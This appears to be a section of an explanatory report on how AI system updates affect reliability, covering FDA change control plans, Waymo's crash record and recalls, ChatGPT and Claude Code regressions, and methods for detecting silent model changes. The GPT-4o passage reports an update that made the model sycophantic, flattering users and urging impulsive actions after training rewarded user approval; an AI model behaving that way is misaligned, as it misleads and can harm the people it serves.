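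Reusing the original study's scans also carried over its weaknesses. The FDA had warned that the scans, taken from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment. It had also disagreed with the study's endpoints, which compared sensitivity with a panel of experts but specificity with a fixed 80%. The panel applied strict criteria and flagged few IPF patients, so its sensitivity was easy to match. It also made few false alarms, but the device did not have to match that. The agency still found "a small probable benefit" and required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after release. If Imvaria switches versions during that study, the results for version 1 will no longer describe the current version. It could avoid this by running version 2 on the study's stored scans.

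If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the plan does not cover it. Imvaria can keep selling the existing version, since FDA does not treat skipping a planned change as a deviation. Releasing the failed update would probably require a new 510(k), because FDA's letter requires one for any deviation from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Without that clearance, the updated device would be considered adulterated and misbranded, and the agency could seize it or seek an injunction.

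A 10-point margin may be suitable for a tool that gives specialists additional information. It would be useless for the invoice agent, because a new model that failed on one payment in 20 would easily pass when compared with an old one that failed on one in 1,000. A company could still borrow the idea of setting the test before the new model arrives, when nobody yet has a reason to lower the standard.

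### Drift across many small updates

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the worry that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Fibresolve's figures show how this could happen even when every update passes a comparison with the version before it.

If the two versions' results had been swapped, with the update flagging 34 of the 83 IPF patients and the old version 37, the interval for the difference would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 points, and the update would still have passed. Three updates in a row that each flagged three fewer of these patients would lower sensitivity from 41% to about 30%, a larger drop than the 10-point margin allows in a single update.

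The best protection against drift is a fixed floor or a comparison with the original version. Fibresolve's protocol has a floor, which could be strict. With 83 IPF patients, an update would have to flag at least 33 to show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%. Version 1 flagged 34, so an update that flagged three fewer would fail. But FDA describes the original sensitivity endpoint as non-inferiority to the expert panel, which identified only 13% of the IPF patients. A floor based on the panel would allow much more drift.

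It is also unclear which version future updates will have to match. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plans as requiring a comparison with the originally authorized version, but FDA's public summary refers to the "prior version". The two were the same for the first update but will differ for the next one.

The law also limits drift when a device with a plan serves as the predicate for a new 510(k). The manufacturer must compare its new device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan, so a series of unreviewed updates can't become the baseline for other products. However, once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the updates, the updated device can serve as a predicate. The FDA does not intend to review again whether each earlier update was adequate, but it asks for a summary of the updates and needs to understand the device's current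 performance.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can check

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* counted 168 devices, 28 of which (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The count leaves out later plans such as Fibresolve's. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

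The number of plans does not show how many updates manufacturers have released under them or how those updates performed. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported low visibility into whether the program was delivering the efficiencies companies wanted. Some plans are also broad. The plan for SleepStageML, Beacon Biosignals' software for identifying sleep stages from brain recordings, covers most of what the software does. Citeline says it allows changes to the signal preprocessing, the machine-learning model, the postprocessing or the signal quality check.

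FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must achieve, but lets companies withhold trade secrets. Fibresolve's summary omits the margin, which became public only because Imvaria's staff helped write a paper about it. In the 2024 count, fewer than half of public summaries included the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the evidence, so outsiders often could not check whether an update had been tested on similar people.

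Supporters reply that requiring a full review of every update would delay improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory delays could keep beneficial updates from patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues add that testing each revision against the earlier version on a locked set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study. The FDA also recommends using labels to inform users about the plan and the updates made under it.

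These are good arguments against a full review of every update, but they do not justify keeping the acceptance limits secret. A hospital that reads "non-inferior" on a public summary cannot tell whether the limit is one point or ten. Publishing the limit and the result for each update would take little work and would let hospitals see whether small losses were building up.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

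The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

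Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation from the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

Providers benefit under both regimes from describing their changes early, but the Act does not require anything as detailed as the FDA's modification protocol. Review under the Act can also be weaker, because providers of many high-risk systems outside medicine assess their own systems, so nobody independent may have examined the planned changes. Medical devices usually get more scrutiny, since the Act generally treats them as high-risk only if device law already requires an outside body to assess them. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on.

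The rule on substantial modifications does not yet bind providers. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

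## Waymo's crash record across software releases

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updates its driving software often and publishes a single crash record that covers every version. It tests each release before deploying it, but it sets the targets itself and doesn't publish them all, so outsiders rely mainly on the cumulative record. By contrast, updates to an AI medical device with a change control plan must pass a test that the FDA agreed to in advance.

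### The cumulative record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

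| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human rate treated as known exactly. They cover only chance variation, not differences in how people and companies report crashes. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

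Peer-reviewed papers report similar results for earlier periods. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2, a range that includes today's 0.67. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reported that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

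Insurance data show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have so far crashed less than human drivers on surface streets.

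### What pooling assumes

Adding up miles from different software releases treats them as if one system had driven them all. The resulting average is valid for the past, but it describes the current release only if that release performs about as well as the earlier ones. The average also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco, so the overall figure could change with the share of miles driven in each city, even if the software stayed the same.

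Waymo defends pooling miles across software releases on its website, arguing that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, that splitting the miles reduces statistical power, and that safety researchers routinely group different products. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine several manufacturers' systems to estimate the technology's overall effect.

The first argument has some force, since Waymo drove about 37% of its total miles in the first half of 2026. Comparing editions of its data gives a rough check on recent performance. EVwire reported that the March 2026 edition, covering more than 220 million miles, showed 707 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, an 82% reduction. The June edition showed 841 fewer, also 82%. Allowing for rounding, these figures imply about 80–86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over the roughly 50 million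 miles added between editions. This suggests that recent software has not performed much worse, although Waymo (2025) warns that its methods can change between editions. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

The comparison with emergency braking is weaker. An average across manufacturers can show that the technology prevents crashes, but a buyer would still want to know whether it works on a particular model.

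Daniels and Tudor's rule, that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, would rule out pooling data across releases to support a claim about the current one. The rule is easier to meet if the claim is only that the release is safer than human drivers. At about 4 million miles a week, less than four weeks without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a release has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Showing with the same confidence that it is no worse than Waymo's own average would take about 271 million miles without such a crash, or more than a year of driving. Salako and colleagues' calculation with vehicle miles could reduce this requirement, but only with a good argument linking the versions.

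The cumulative average can therefore hide a large deterioration. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran on the whole fleet for four weeks. Waymo would have about 22 injury crashes instead of 11, and its cumulative reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo's engineers would probably notice the extra crashes, but a reader of the published total would not. Serious-injury crashes happen only about once every 90 million miles, so even the engineers could not detect a doubling of their rate within four weeks.

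Waymo treats its effect on crash rates and the safety of a new release as separate questions. It uses its approval process, not its cumulative crash record, to answer the second. The record supports that process, since releases that have passed it have done well on average, but like any developer's good history, it cannot show that the next release is safe.

### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the approval process from inside the company. Reviewers assess each candidate, meaning a specific combination of software and hardware for a specific use, against twelve criteria. Some concern the quality of the work, such as whether engineers have completed the safety analyses and dealt with known bugs. Others concern driving:

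- In simulated conflicts that other road users cause, reviewers compare the software's ability to avoid a collision with a reference model, such as an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard.
- They predict collision rates at each level of severity from real and simulated events, then compare them with human rates and with earlier releases.
- They check compliance with traffic rules, both in set scenarios and in rates of violations on the road.

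The evidence combines tests of the candidate release with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant". How much Waymo relies on the older data depends on how much has changed, and a new sensor suite or vehicle model may call for extra reviews. This is more flexible than discarding all the older data or keeping all of it, but Favarò and colleagues give no rule for deciding when old data are no longer relevant.

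A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation on the release, and a Safety Board decides. It makes an overall judgment instead of calculating a total risk, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. The board can also limit deployment by excluding conditions such as dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage, dividing that mileage among cities, and installing the software on only part of the fleet at first. These limits reduce the harm that an undetected fault can do while the new version builds its own record.

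Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, as the FDA's plans require, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they are or how narrowly a release passed.

### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. As with the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor, an existing part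 became dangerous because of a change elsewhere.

Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known case of the fault happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The fault therefore doesn't affect the crash comparison, which counts the faulty release's miles the same as any others.

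Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three violations in December and one on 12 January 2026, which brought the Austin school district's total for the school year to 24. The district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

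The January case had a different immediate cause. According to a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Waymo may have fixed the fault that led to its recall without making the whole system, including its remote staff, reliable around school buses.

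In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That does not show that the fix made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. NHTSA's notice also does not include a rate per school bus encountered. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

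The school district and Waymo relied on different records. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo answered that its performance had improved since the update and that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than the human benchmark. That figure is relevant to pedestrian safety in general, but it is weak evidence of how one release handles one rare situation. An Austin police official pointed out that about 98% of the drivers cited for passing a bus that semester were not cited again. His comparison treats the whole fleet as one driver, which is harsh because the fleet covers far more miles than any person, but Waymo does the same when it pools its miles.

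### Freeways and the repeated fix

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles, so the cumulative record was never direct evidence of its safety on freeways.

In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo paused freeway service in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, near Burlingame, California. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

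California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. The DMV said these had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. It was still working on the freeway remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

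The school-bus recall was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and the company has filed at least four more since. One of these, for driving into floodwater, covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. This is some support for pooling data from both generations, since systems that share a weakness probably share strengths too, but it also means that a fault can survive a change of generation. Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict driving in bad weather and update its maps, which reduced the cars' exposure to floodwater without correcting the fault.

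### What regulators require when the software changes

Waymo does not need federal approval for a new software release. It must report crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects, so NHTSA usually acts after a release is on the road. NHTSA's recall report on the school-bus fault mentions only Waymo's internal decisions before the company deployed the fix.

California requires permits for driverless testing and commercial service, and the DMV approves the conditions under which the cars may operate. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that the DMV had approved an amendment to its deployment permit in November 2025 and, separately, a new vehicle platform. These approvals mainly control where the cars may operate and which vehicles Waymo may use. Rules adopted in April 2026 also let the DMV place targeted restrictions on a fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis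 Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The freeway order is one such restriction, and Waymo may still operate on surface streets.

UN Regulation 156 regulates the update process more directly. It applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing software updates. For each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval and, if so, get any further approval needed before release. An identification number links the software in each regulated system to its approval. Like aviation's change impact analysis, the process depends on engineers recognizing what an update affects, and Waymo's August 2025 release shows how hard that can be. The regulation does not specify how many of the old version's miles count for the new one.

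To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can continue testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has not published a required number of miles or encounters, so it will have to judge how much evidence is enough.

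## Quality drops after updates to ChatGPT and Claude Code

Waymo files a public report when it recalls a faulty release. Companies that build on AI services often get much less information about changes, because a developer can change the model, the scaffold or the serving software without changing the product's name. An operator who doesn't know about the change will keep adding successes to a record that now covers two different systems.

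### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

An early study of such changes went viral in July 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated both models without renaming them, but it also offered dated copies, called snapshots, through its API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. The team gave the March and June snapshots the same prompts. These were some of the results, as percentages of correct answers or working programs:

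| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a type of integer defined by its digits | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| The same code without the extra text around it | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The two rows on code describe the same programs. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the automatic judge rejected most of the results. With the marks removed, more of its programs passed than in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worked less well in any pipeline that expected bare code.

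Individual answers also changed more than average scores did. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that 4.2% to 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong, while up to 4% went from wrong to right. Some changes are random, so Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, compared with 27% between the March and June snapshots.

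Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then adjust its behavior through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and happens regularly. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the right answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors.

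The published figures come from a revised test that includes 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. This does not settle the dispute, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from a range where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30, while Narayanan and Kapoor left such numbers out. A model that recognized even numbers and multiples of five, and guessed "prime" for most others, would do well on the first set and badly on the second. The March version therefore did more than guess, but the results do not show that the June version had lost an ability. The June version often ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer on the prime-number test was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March.

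The distinction matters less for an operator's reliability record, since a wrong payment is a failure whether the model could not read the invoice or only formatted the amount differently. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behavior can break a product. If the model still has the ability, a new prompt may restore the earlier behavior, but the operator has to test the new configuration.

OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most metrics had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Pinning a snapshot gave only temporary protection, because OpenAI kept each one for a few months. These models are long out of date, and the figures don't measure current ones.

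### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

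The update combined several changes to training. During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favor agreeable answers. For a similar reason, European railway rules require engineers to consider the combined effect of changes.

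Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on answers to high-stakes questions, and it had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. The small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

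The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the new training had rewarded the model partly for good ratings. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well on such a test. Only hand testing could catch a problem nobody had written a test for. Still, OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how much weight their warning deserved at the time.

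OpenAI said it would now treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hand testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Announcements matter to anyone keeping a reliability record. After the rollback, a user could reasonably count the earlier version's successes again, but only if they knew which conversations had taken place on the withdrawn version.

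### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. The symptoms varied widely depending on when people used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

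Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the scaffold. None of them altered a model, and the API worked normally throughout.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
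| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted the loss, made medium the default, and told users in a dialog box. Users disagreed with this tradeoff, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Their operational profile may explain the disagreement, because a small average loss on a test set could be a large loss for people who mainly give the agent hard problems.

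The second change was meant only to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the scaffold was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did this on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. The model had less and less information about its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

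This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that began with a fresh session could not trigger it. The counter fault that Daniels and Tudor describe is hard to catch for the same reason. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

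Anthropic made the third change to prepare for Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than Opus 4.6. A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the line with the new model. When it later investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider range of tests than before. On one of these tests, the length limits lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each, so Anthropic withdrew them.

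A drop of this size is easy to miss. If an agent solves 70% of test tasks before a change and 67% after it, the standard error of the difference with 500 tasks per version is about 3 points, so chance could easily hide the drop. An evaluator would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, though running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. Chance can also create a drop, particularly when someone picks one evaluation out of many, but that is less likely here because the same drop appeared in two models.

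The three changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. At least one of the changes was in effect on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Someone who used the default settings and left sessions idle could have used four different faulty configurations, so a success rate for the whole period would not describe any of them.

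Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It will also run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. It promises longer trials and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence. Those trials and releases may not catch a bug like the one that deleted reasoning, because nobody expected that change to affect quality. Change impact analysis has the same weakness. The account comes from Anthropic itself and gives no measurements of the drop in quality apart from the 3% figure, so outsiders cannot check whether the three changes explain all the complaints.

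### Faults in the serving software

A service can also get worse when neither the model nor the scaffold has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that ran its models in August and September 2025.

The first sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there. Failures of this kind are not independent, so one customer could have a long clean record while another got repeated poor answers from what was nominally the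 same model.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August they rewrote the code to correct the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround's clean record had depended partly on its hiding a separate bug, which nobody had yet found, in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. After the removal, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

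Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. It gives several reasons why these missed the faults:

- Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final scores looked normal.
- Symptoms and rates differed between hardware platforms.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.
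- Engineers had no clear way to link the complaints to particular changes.

It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. That would help with a fault like the misrouting, which occurs only there.

The rates also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The second fault affected neither platform. A company that pinned the model version would still have been exposed to these faults, and a reliability record from one platform would have been an imperfect guide to reliability on another.

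### Detecting a silent update from outside

Some updates are discovered only when outsiders repeat a test. Many API names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version, so an agent's results can drift even between the changes that its developer logs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The paper also points out that neither this experiment nor the 2023 study states the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no change" is hard to interpret.

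In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two samples of answers. In their main setup, the user collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the original model, then does the same with the service under suspicion. Language models choose words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if nothing has changed. The user therefore tests whether old and new answers differ more than answers from the same source do.

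To measure this, the test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word. Suppose two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old and a new answer match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the expected distance would be zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the user can repeatedly mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the user concludes that the service has changed.

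Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by storing the parameters at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. The median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%, though the test was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision. They also examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

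The test needs a sample from before the change. Anyone can get one for a model whose parameters are public, but a customer of ChatGPT or Claude must have saved answers in advance. The test also detects any difference in the answers, whether or not they got worse. On coding problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed, and some services with very different answers were about equally accurate. The test can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 answers would have included about two from the wrong servers.

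Repeating this test every hour is expensive, so later methods use much shorter answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to the minimum, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token, but on these prompts it sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model settles on one token. The team monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

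Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per service per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, which sends a service a single letter and records the probabilities it reports for the first token of its reply. Hourly checks on 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The rates were comparable for several hosting companies, including 0.8 changes per service per year at Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. Most of these services host openly available models, so the rates may not apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own.

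Neither method works on every service. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team could reach report probabilities. The other team found nearly tied prompts on 78% of the services they searched, and two services hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The methods can also detect changes as small as a single step of further training, and they cannot identify the cause of a change. *You've Changed*, a 2025 paper on another test of this kind, suggests that developers could share the cost through community-run observatories.

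An alarm from such a test would show the invoice company when a new configuration may have begun, but not how many of the company's 3,000 successes still count. The absence of an alarm would prove even less. Tests that call the API directly would have found nothing wrong during the Claude Code episode, because all three faults were in the scaffold. The company would also need to test the whole agent, perhaps by running it on 300 stored invoices a day. If the failure rate jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the company would see about six failures on the first day. If the rate doubled, the chance of seeing any failure that day would rise only from 26% to 45%, and the company could easily dismiss a failure as bad luck.

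## How long evaluation results stayed valid for one interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimated that evaluation results for Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by video, stayed valid for about five weeks, but their data would also fit anything from one week to 21. The company micro1 uses Zara in recruiting people for AI training and other remote jobs. Zara uses one model for live speech and another for reasoning and tool calls, and it conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study.

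### Interviews, reviewers and deployments

From late March 2026, micro1 had reviewers watch recordings of real interviews and score them on nine families of checks, including latency, conversation structure and the match between sound and picture. A family's score is the share of its checks that the interview passed. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index measured in standard deviations across recordings. Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

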